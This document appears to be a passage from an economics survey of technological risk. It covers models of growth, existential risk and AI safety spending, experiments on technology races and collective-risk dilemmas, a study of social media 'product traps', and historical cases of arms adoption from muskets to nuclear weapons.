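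In the 2024 model, a planner chooses the share *x* of potential consumption *A* that people may enjoy and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and giving up half of consumption cuts it to a quarter. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the planner discounts the future at the same rate. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is set at 1.5, so an extra dollar is worth an eighth as much to someone who has become four times as rich.

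The yearly risk rises and then falls, in an "existential risk Kuznets curve" named by analogy with the idea that pollution does the same as countries grow richer. If the model starts in 1949, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today and peaks at roughly 0.18 per cent around 2049, when the planner first gives up consumption for safety. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. Leaping forward by ten years now would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

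Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption stays valuable enough that a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even under the best policy.

Even when γ is 1.5, risk falls slowly and people must give up much of their potential consumption. By the model's formulas, the yearly risk eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The share of potential consumption that people enjoy halves about every 58 years. After three halvings, a society that started by consuming everything it could would be giving up seven eighths of its potential consumption. Consumption would still grow by 0.8 per cent a year, but no society has shown that it would keep making sacrifices on that scale.

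### When faster growth raises the risk

Faster growth lowers the total state risk without any change in policy only if it speeds up protective technologies along with dangerous ones. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexamples, safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. The yearly risk is *A* divided by (1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is time in years. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing similarly assumes that safety advances at a rate neither firm controls. Much of the disagreement between supporters of acceleration and of pacing may therefore be about whether safety research can keep up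 when everything else speeds up.

With transition risk, the effect of speed depends on whether simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones. In the model, the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, as in the simple urn, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed lowers the chance of surviving 1,000 inventions from 37 to 24 per cent, and if ζ is 0.5, it raises the chance to 49 per cent. Stopping altogether is safest when transition risk is the only danger.

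If a planner is already spending on safety, however, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values above. This result relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, and contrast it with safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself.

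The real world probably has both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025, December version) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Growth can still be too fast. Suppose people need 1,000 more inventions to reach safety, and existing technologies carry a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent until then. Suppose also that experiments add another 0.1 per cent a year at ten inventions a year, and 0.4 per cent at twenty.

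| Inventions a year | Total state risk | Total transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 78% |

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, treats Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as a case against slowing down. But a passage it quotes from the paper allows for an example like this one, in which a world producing twenty inventions a year would be safer producing ten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth helps in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

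The assumption of a single planner is harder to defend. In a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that states may build dangerous weapons for fear of conquest, however rich they are. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise race to build AGI even when they expect to end up worse off. Wealth might make each state or firm care more about safety and still leave it unsafe to hold back alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result, and a race is one way such a failure could happen.

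The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the 2020 draft for a different reason. According to an online *Summary* of his argument, the draft assumed that consumption drives existential risk, whereas the growth of technology plausibly drives the worst risks. The 2024 version makes the risk depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism. But the model still depends on somebody having the power to act on the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that an advanced AI's values could be locked in before anyone realizes that rising consumption increases the risk, and that nobody might then take the necessary measures.

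### How much risk is growth worth?

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) considers when a society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In a simple version, from notes on a talk at the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow faster and adds to the chance of extinction. The planner maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption.

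Suppose that AI raises consumption by about 10 per cent a year, that it carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, and that a year of life is at first worth six times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, a planner would use AI for 40 years and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner would stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 per cent. Unlimited wealth would then raise utility only from 6 to 7, so the planner would never accept a risk above one in seven.

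In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) finds the same sharp drop when the risk is a one-time gamble. He reports that a society with logarithmic utility would accept a 33 per cent risk, but that the limit falls to 2 per cent or less when γ is 2 or 3. He explains that people who already live well need extra years of life more than extra consumption, such as a fourth flat-screen television.

Jones finds that if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even a society with γ = 3 would accept a risk of extinction of about 25 per cent. For a person alive today, death from cancer and death from AI are equally bad, so only the total risk of death matters. But extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, so a planner who valued them too would accept less risk.

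Unlike Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Jones treats a world that stops developing AI as safe from existential risk. If nuclear weapons or engineered diseases already threaten civilization, AI would be worth more than his model implies if it reduced those dangers, and less if it made them worse.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on making AI safer, if the spending were effective enough.

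In the central case of Jones's model, the risk without spending is 1 per cent, the dangerous period lasts ten years, and at most half of the risk can be removed. The first dollar spent on safety yields about three dollars of benefit. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, the best amount to spend would be zero. In most of the cases he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified, even if future generations are given no value. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026), where he works, and in some scenarios the justified amount is over 20 per cent of GDP.

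Actual spending is far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think this leaves out much regulation and spending that also serves other purposes. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) says such underinvestment occurs because much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

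Jones's advice to spend heavily now seems to conflict with the 2024 growth model, in which the planner spends nothing on safety until about 2049. The difference comes partly from the assumed return on the first dollar spent on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the planner's delay potentially unappealing, and explain that spending would start earlier if the first safety measures were cheap and very effective. Assuming this would not change how quickly the risk falls in the long run.

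The probabilities in both models are assumptions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose a present risk of about 0.1 per cent a year to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. Jones's 1 per cent over ten years comes to the same yearly rate, but agreement between two assumptions is weak evidence that the rate is right.

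## Experiments on races, shared catastrophe and unwanted products

Models of races and growth rest on assumptions about what people want and how they choose. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by setting the payoffs, changing one and watching what people do. In one experiment, pairs of players raced to develop a technology. In two others, groups tried to prevent a disaster that would hit every member. In a fourth, students named the price at which they would leave social media, either alone or together with the other participants at their university.

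### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited paid volunteers online and paired them. Each player played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Players could see each other's earlier moves and positions. The main analysis covers 338 people.

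The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

A player who made Unsafe moves and then won or tied risked a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. The table gives a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds.

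| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe, against an always Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe once, against an always Safe rival | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so Unsafe development is not collectively self-defeating. At higher levels of risk, both players do much worse if they keep choosing Unsafe. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and even in the most dangerous version that one move carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

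Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected a player's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both versions. A winner who chose Unsafe that often had about a one in three chance of losing everything in the 60 per cent version, and an even chance in the 90 per cent version.

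The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, and its Unsafe share was 64 per cent. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference, but the summary statistics are clear.) The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for the pairing and for players' age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The mix of players also differed, with South Africans making up 69 per cent in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

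### Copying a rival and falling behind

The paper's main claims come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing the data. The better supported claim is that players copied their rivals. In the two most detailed regressions, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9 (coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64). That would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 per cent to about 65 per cent. These figures apply to a player whose own last move was Safe and whose position was average.

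The type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, gives a smaller coefficient, 0.28. The *p*-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, is 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players tended to choose Unsafe anyway.

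The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. The next table gives the estimated effect of being one step further ahead, in the same units as the coefficients above. Negative numbers fit the claim, because they mean that players take more risks the further behind they are. The researchers ran the regression with and without an adjustment for the player's first move in the race.

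| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Without the adjustment | With the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

The effect of a lead on choosing Unsafe is clearly negative only when both players have just chosen Safe. Even then, it is statistically significant at the 5% level with the adjustment (*p* = 0.048) but not without it (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The estimate is also slightly positive in simpler regressions that assume a lead has the same effect in every situation.

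A player gets ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so people who like the faster option tend to be in front. This makes it hard to tell whether players' choices reflect their position or their habits. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their regressions show associations, not what a single move causes.

They also built an evolutionary model to explain the results, similar to one Han had developed earlier with other colleagues. Each player always chooses Safe, always chooses Unsafe, or starts with one of them and then copies the rival. The model reproduces the broad differences between the three versions, but the researchers chose its strategies after seeing the data. It also fits best when players hardly favour successful strategies over unsuccessful ones, so the fit is weak evidence that competition produced the pattern.

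The experiment's greatest limitation for the study of adoption traps is that the risk was private. A setback did not harm the rival, and a player who lost the race faced no risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The experiment also had no comparison group of people who developed the technology without a rival, so we cannot separate the effect of competition on Unsafe play from the effect of the higher payments for each Unsafe move.

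### Groups that must pay to prevent a disaster

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) studied a danger shared by every member of a group. Six players each started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the experiment.

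Paying into the fund is like giving up a harmful technology, because the person who does it makes a sacrifice that protects everyone. A fair share was €20 each, which left each player with €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each player could expect to keep €4 when the risk was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. A group was clearly better off reaching the target only when the risk was 90 per cent.

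Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the risk was 90 per cent, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reran that version as a baseline. The failures at 90 per cent are striking because self-interest did not require them. If the other five players had paid in €100 between them, the sixth would keep €20 by paying the last €20 and could expect to keep only €4 by paying nothing. This makes the version an assurance game, in which reaching the target was the best outcome for everyone.

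Groups can do better when they can communicate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a version of the game by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made the first three rounds unequal by having three poor players pay the maximum and three rich players pay nothing. When the players took over, the rich went on paying much less than the poor. But many more groups reached the target if players could make non-binding announcements of how much they meant to give, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference.

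In the experiments behind *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players also did better when they could share their feelings about the game and their expectations. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, but did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

### Why an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation

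Players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much they had to raise. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether cooperation depends on that knowledge. Its participants were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips to prevent a disaster. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group.

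In the basic version, each student lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was €15, but a computerized spinning wheel set the number of chips needed, anywhere from 100 to 200, after everyone had chosen. The fourth combined both uncertainties. Before buying, students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

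The next table shows how an uncertain threshold changes the incentives, using the experiment's prices and an average loss of €15. It gives the expected final payoff for one student.

| | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys an equal share of the group's best total | €32.50 | €30.00 |
| The student buys only the ten cheap chips, the others as before | €22.25 | €38.00 |
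| Nobody buys any chips | €16.00 | €16.00 |

When the threshold is known, the group's best total is 150 chips, or 15 each. If the others each buy 15, a student who buys even one fewer causes the disaster and loses far more than the price of that chip, so buying 15 is the best choice.

With an uncertain threshold, the group's best total is 200 chips, which removes the danger entirely. But each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Including the ordinary return of €0.05, a chip that costs €1 returns just €0.20 to its buyer, although it brings the whole group €2. Each student gains by leaving the expensive chips to others, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty had the same effect in the earlier example of 100 actors who did not know how many adoptions would trigger a disaster.

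The students behaved largely as this reasoning predicts.

| Version | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of loss uncertain | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of escape. The other four had at best a 20 per cent chance, and all four lost on the spin of the wheel. Barrett and Dannenberg's theory was too pessimistic in predicting that nobody in these groups would buy any chips. About three in ten players bought none, but slightly more bought exactly the ten cheap ones.

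Students who knew where the danger began cooperated, and uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't harm their cooperation. Disagreement over how severe a disaster would be may therefore matter less for cooperation than disagreement over how far people can go before causing one, at least when even the mildest disaster would be worth preventing.

The pledges also fit Baliga and Sjöström's finding that talk can help in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, groups proposed higher targets and students pledged slightly more, but at least three quarters of them bought less than they had pledged. In a questionnaire, students said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

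Even when the threshold was known, one unreliable member could cause the disaster for the whole group. In both groups that failed, one of the ten students did so by contributing far less than promised. A pause by several AI developers would have the same weakness if it left no room for error.

### Repeating the test

In a follow-up that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in which the threshold might lie, which helped much only when the range was very small. No group avoided disaster when the threshold could be anywhere between 135 and 165 chips, or between 140 and 160. Four in ten did when the range was 145 to 155. When the threshold was known, eight in ten again avoided disaster.

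Students in both experiments played only once, whereas governments and firms can watch what others do and adjust. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore ran a ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Participants played in groups of six and had $40 each. If a group failed to prevent the disaster, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the groups with an uncertain threshold received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

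| Information about the threshold | Average group contribution | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway through | $109.40 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway through | $124.20 | 70% |

The first two rows confirm that uncertainty about the threshold lowers the success rate. The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The rise in success from 30 to 70 per cent is less certain, since each version had only ten groups and a difference that large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.179). Only two of the ten groups that received the narrower warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost just $22 per player.

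Uncertainty harmed cooperation less here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a perfectly coordinated group facing the full range would have paid about $107 and accepted a 56 per cent chance of disaster, because complete safety would have cost everything the players had. Groups actually paid an average of $101, close to that amount and far above the $11 expected from narrowly self-interested players. Much of the gap between 90 and 30 per cent therefore comes from the expense of guarding against the threshold, not from a failure to cooperate.

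The experiments still suggest that a vague danger supports an agreement only weakly, though Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, both firms can see how much capability is safe. If developers had to guess where the danger began, each might assume that its next small advance wouldn't matter, just as the students assumed that one more chip wouldn't matter and declined to buy it.

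### Products that their own users would rather abolish

In games like these, the researcher decides what each outcome is worth. Bursztyn and colleagues instead asked people about social media apps they already used. The final version of their study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025, but the figures below come from the manuscript they revised after peer review.

The argument depends on how other people's use of a product affects those who don't use it. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value of using an app when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of not using it. These correspond to Schelling's curves for adopters and abstainers. Both values are measured relative to a world in which nobody uses the app, so *u*(0, 0) is zero.

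Economists usually value a free app by asking how much money a person would want for giving it up. The answer measures *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), because everyone else keeps the app. If being left out is unpleasant, *u*(0, *X*) is negative and the answer exaggerates how much the app improves the user's life. To find out whether the user benefits from the app's existence, a researcher needs *u*(1, *X*) alone. When *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*) is positive but *u*(1, *X*) is negative, the user is in what Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap, a form of the adoption trap described earlier.

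To measure these values, the researchers asked American college students to consider deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under three conditions. In the first, the student would leave alone. In the second, the researchers would already have asked all the other participants at the student's university to leave in return for payment. In the third, the student chose whether all participants at the university, including the student, would leave together.

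| Average value to current users | TikTok | Instagram | Maps apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the app while others keep it | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Keeping the app while other participants leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Everyone keeping the app instead of all leaving | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

TikTok users wanted $55 to leave the app on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave. People who didn't use the apps would have paid more, an average of $65 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram.

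If the three averages are taken at face value, a TikTok user who loses $24 when everyone has the app, but wants $55 to be the only one to leave, must expect to lose $79 by being left out. The trap for the average user is as follows.

| | Others leave TikTok | Others stay |
|---|---|---|
| **User leaves** | $0 | −$79 |
| **User stays** | $39 | −$24 |

Staying is better by $39 if the others leave and by $55 if they stay. Staying is therefore a dominant strategy, although everyone would be better off if they all left. The Instagram averages follow the same pattern. If this is right, helping students leave at the same time would not be enough, because most would want to come back. Bursztyn and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, but caution that they did not study how use would change over time.

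### The incentives for honest answers

Students have no reason to think carefully if they are merely asked what an app is worth, so Bursztyn and colleagues told them that a computer would generate an offer and that their answers would decide whether they took part at that price. Their answers could not change the size of the offer, so exaggerating could only make a student miss a good deal. The students made a series of yes-or-no choices that narrowed each valuation to a $20 range.

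One randomly selected student would decide on the joint exit for everyone, and the researchers would pay the others the amounts they had asked for. Students who preferred a joint exit then chose between that and being paid to keep everyone's accounts open. A student who turned down $40 was in effect paying $40 for the exit. If the selected student went back to the app early, the deactivation would end for everyone, so nobody could choose to remove the others and then return alone.

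The joint exit depended on recruiting more than two thirds of the students at a university. That never happened, so the exit was never carried out. The company that supplied the participants had, on average, only 7 per cent of undergraduates at the sampled colleges on its panel. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have come close to deception.

Students nevertheless put the chance of a joint Instagram exit at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely did not value the app more highly, which is some evidence that doubt about the exit did not cause the negative results. But each student had only a tiny chance of being the one who decided, so they had little incentive to answer the third question accurately.

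### How firm the social media result is

The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Answers varied widely, and the average of −$6 among 235 Instagram users has a standard error of about $7, so the true average could easily be zero. The median Instagram user valued the app's existence at $10. For TikTok, the average is almost five standard errors below zero. However, the ranking was reversed on an unpaid question, where 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, compared with only 33 per cent of TikTok users.

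Maps apps served as a check, because a person who doesn't use one rarely feels left out. Users wanted to keep them even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up, so the questions did not automatically produce negative answers. But the value users placed on the apps still fell in that case, from $49 to $17. To explain the drop, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may dislike large technology companies or other people's use of their phones.

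This $32 fall affects the size of the result. If $32 of the fall for social media also had nothing to do with being left out, subtracting that amount would make the average value of everyone keeping the app about +$8 for TikTok and +$26 for Instagram. That adjustment may be too large, since being annoyed by other people's phone use is also a real harm. The fall for Instagram was about $21 larger than the fall for maps, which is better evidence that social media makes life worse for people who don't use it. Among Instagram users who would prefer a world without the app, 76 per cent gave fear of missing out as a reason for still using it. Among the equivalent TikTok users, 40 per cent gave that reason and a third mentioned addiction.

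The participants were also self-selected. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users approached were willing to take part, and people attached to an app are less likely to volunteer to give it up. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Including them with the volunteers would lower the share who prefer this from 57 to about 47 per cent. It therefore seems likely that a large minority of users are trapped, but the average loss could be limited to those who volunteered.

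In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44 per cent of people who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it. When asked more directly about the pace of technology, 91 per cent of the iPhone owners surveyed said they would have liked Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Respondents had nothing at stake in these answers, which do not show that owners would pay more for a phone from a company that released new models less often.

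### From volunteers to states and firms

The sums in these experiments were small. The prize in the technology race was worth £2, and reaching a known threshold in Magdeburg was worth €16.50 to each student. A government that gives up a weapon may risk losing a war, and a company that delays a product may risk bankruptcy. Higher stakes could make people more careful about a disaster or more afraid of losing to a rival, and the experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

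States and firms also make decisions differently from volunteers at a computer. They have months to decide and specialists to check the arithmetic. They can sign contracts, inspect each other and punish a broken promise, none of which the students in the threshold games could do. These differences favour cooperation, but others work against it. Everyone in the threshold games saw the same rules and bore the same loss, whereas a company's leaders may gain personally from winning while most of the danger falls on other people, and officials may hide a programme from their colleagues as well as from rivals.

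Effects are most likely to hold outside the laboratory when researchers produced them by changing only one condition. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, students usually prevented the disaster when they knew the threshold and never did when they didn't know it. Governments could have the same difficulty, because it comes from the payoffs and not from anything peculiar to students. The success rates themselves are less useful as forecasts, because they come from about ten groups in each version and depend on prices and losses that the researchers chose.

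None of the four experiments combined a race with a shared disaster, as most models of AI development do. A closer test would give only some players a rival, and an accident would harm both rivals instead of only the one who caused it. The test could measure how much more risk people take because they are competing, and whether they slow down when the danger is shared.

Even that test would not show which game real developers are playing, because the researcher would still choose the payoffs. Bursztyn and colleagues' method comes closer, since it measures what people actually want. An AI company could be asked how much compensation it would need to pause alone, and how much it would pay for all its rivals to pause with it. But a company might gain by misstating its answers, which could influence regulators, investors and rivals, whereas a student who misstated the value of TikTok could only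 lose by it.

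## Historical cases of adoption and restraint

In seven historical cases, from the first farms to nuclear weapons, people had far more at stake than the volunteers in those experiments. The same questions apply to each case: what an adopter gained, what people lost when adoption became general, whether a non-adopter could survive, whether others could see who had adopted, and what happened.

### Early farming

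People began to cultivate cereals about 12,000 years ago. *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (Bowles, 2011) gives evidence that they did not switch because farming produced more food for less work. Bowles used records of recent foragers and of farmers with only hand tools, and counted the time spent on processing grain and replacing seed and stored food that spoiled. Farmers got 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and foragers 1,662, so the farmers' return was 63 per cent of the foragers'. Allowing for the delay before a harvest and the risk of depending on a few crops lowers it to 58 per cent.

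The estimates are rough. One statistical test shows a clear difference between the two groups, but in another, which compares the averages, the difference falls just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level. But most of the known biases favour farming, because recent farmers had metal tools and much better crops than the first farmers. About 76 per cent of a harvest of modern domesticated einkorn wheat is edible, compared with 46 per cent for wild einkorn.

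A family could still gain by growing a little grain, because it would give up only its least rewarding foraging. But that makes it hard to explain why people gave up foraging almost entirely, since the last wild foods they abandoned would have been the best. Bowles suggests that farming gave groups an advantage. Settled people could raise children more easily, so their numbers grew. Because their stores and livestock attracted looters, they had a reason to invest in weapons. Larger and better-armed groups could then take land from foragers, even if each farmer worked harder for a meal.

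If so, farming was close to an adoption trap, but researchers disagree about whether farmers were worse off. Many early farmers were smaller and less healthy than the foragers before them. *The Concept of Fertility in the Field of Fruit Growing* quotes Jared Diamond's view that agriculture was "in many ways a catastrophe from which we have never recovered". But living close to other people and to animals could have made farmers ill even if farming was productive. Bowles and Choi (2019) also suggest, in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, that the first farmers might have gained from clearer ownership. Crops and tame animals are easier to own than wild plants and animals, and clear ownership could have prevented damaging fights within a group.

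Bowles and Choi count at most about a dozen places where farming began independently, although tens of thousands of separate populations existed at the time. The pressure to adopt farming may therefore have come mainly from neighbours who already farmed.

### Muskets in New Zealand

That pressure is easier to see in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, where European traders sold muskets to Māori tribes. According to NZHistory's *Musket Wars*, the northern rivals Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Whātua armed first, and soon all the tribes were trading for muskets. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika collected several hundred muskets in Sydney on his way home from England. DigitalNZ's *The Musket Wars 1818 - 1830s* describes a tribe without muskets in the early fighting as "completely defenceless" and likely to be annihilated or enslaved.

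Arming was expensive. Keane's *Musket wars* explains that tribes had to produce more pigs and other goods to trade for muskets, which cost most when demand was highest. Each tribe's purchases therefore probably made it harder for the others to defend themselves, because they threatened the other tribes and raised the price of muskets. The wars may have killed about 20,000 people, directly or indirectly, although Te Ara's *The musket-wars period* notes that nobody knows the true number. The fighting wound down because, by the 1830s, the survivors were tired of war and their economies could no longer support it, not because they had agreed to disarm.

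Historians disagree about how much of this the musket caused. Angela Ballara argues that the wars were about custom and old grievances and would have happened without muskets, but with less destruction. According to NZHistory, she and James Belich give more weight to the potato, which created a food surplus. RNZ's *The Musket Wars* reports that others doubt such unreliable and inaccurate guns could have been decisive by themselves. No one has a good estimate of how many additional deaths resulted from the general adoption of muskets. The case for a trap is strongest for the individual tribe, which had good reason to fear being the last to arm.

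### Guns and slave raiding in West Africa

In the "gun-slave cycle", raiders use firearms to seize captives, sell them to European traders and buy more firearms with the proceeds. Their neighbours then have a reason to buy guns too, and to raid to pay for them.

Whatley (2017) tested this idea in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, using yearly data on British trade with Africa and on slave voyages. He found that gunpowder imports and slave exports kept returning to a stable long-run relationship. When gunpowder imports rose above the level this relationship implied, more slave exports followed. This is what one would expect if guns helped raiders take captives rather than serving only as payment. The result also held in 17 placebo tests, which check whether the method finds an effect where none should exist.

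The pattern may not have lasted the whole century. An earlier paper, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (Whatley 2014), found a cycle in the first half of the century but a different pattern in the second. Totals for the British trade also cannot show why any particular community bought guns. A state that raided unarmed neighbours and was never raided itself gained from guns at their expense, so its use of them was predatory rather than self-defeating. The trap existed only for communities that armed out of fear and would have preferred that nobody had guns. Trade records count cargoes, so they do not show how many such communities there were.

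### The nuclear arms race

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025, since updated) estimate that it had fallen by 83 per cent, to about 12,187, by the start of 2026. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent arms control agreements.

Armed forces have about 9,745 nuclear warheads available for use, and that number is rising again. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the total number of warheads in existence will probably start to rise too, because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. New START, the last treaty that limited the two largest arsenals, has expired.

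Unlike a tribe without muskets, a state without nuclear weapons usually survives. Only nine states have them, although some others rely on a nuclear-armed ally. It is also hard to say whether the nuclear states are worse off than they would be if nobody had the weapons. Supporters of deterrence credit them with preventing a third world war, while critics point to the risk of a far worse one. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, argues that the recent conflict between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, challenges the logic of deterrence.

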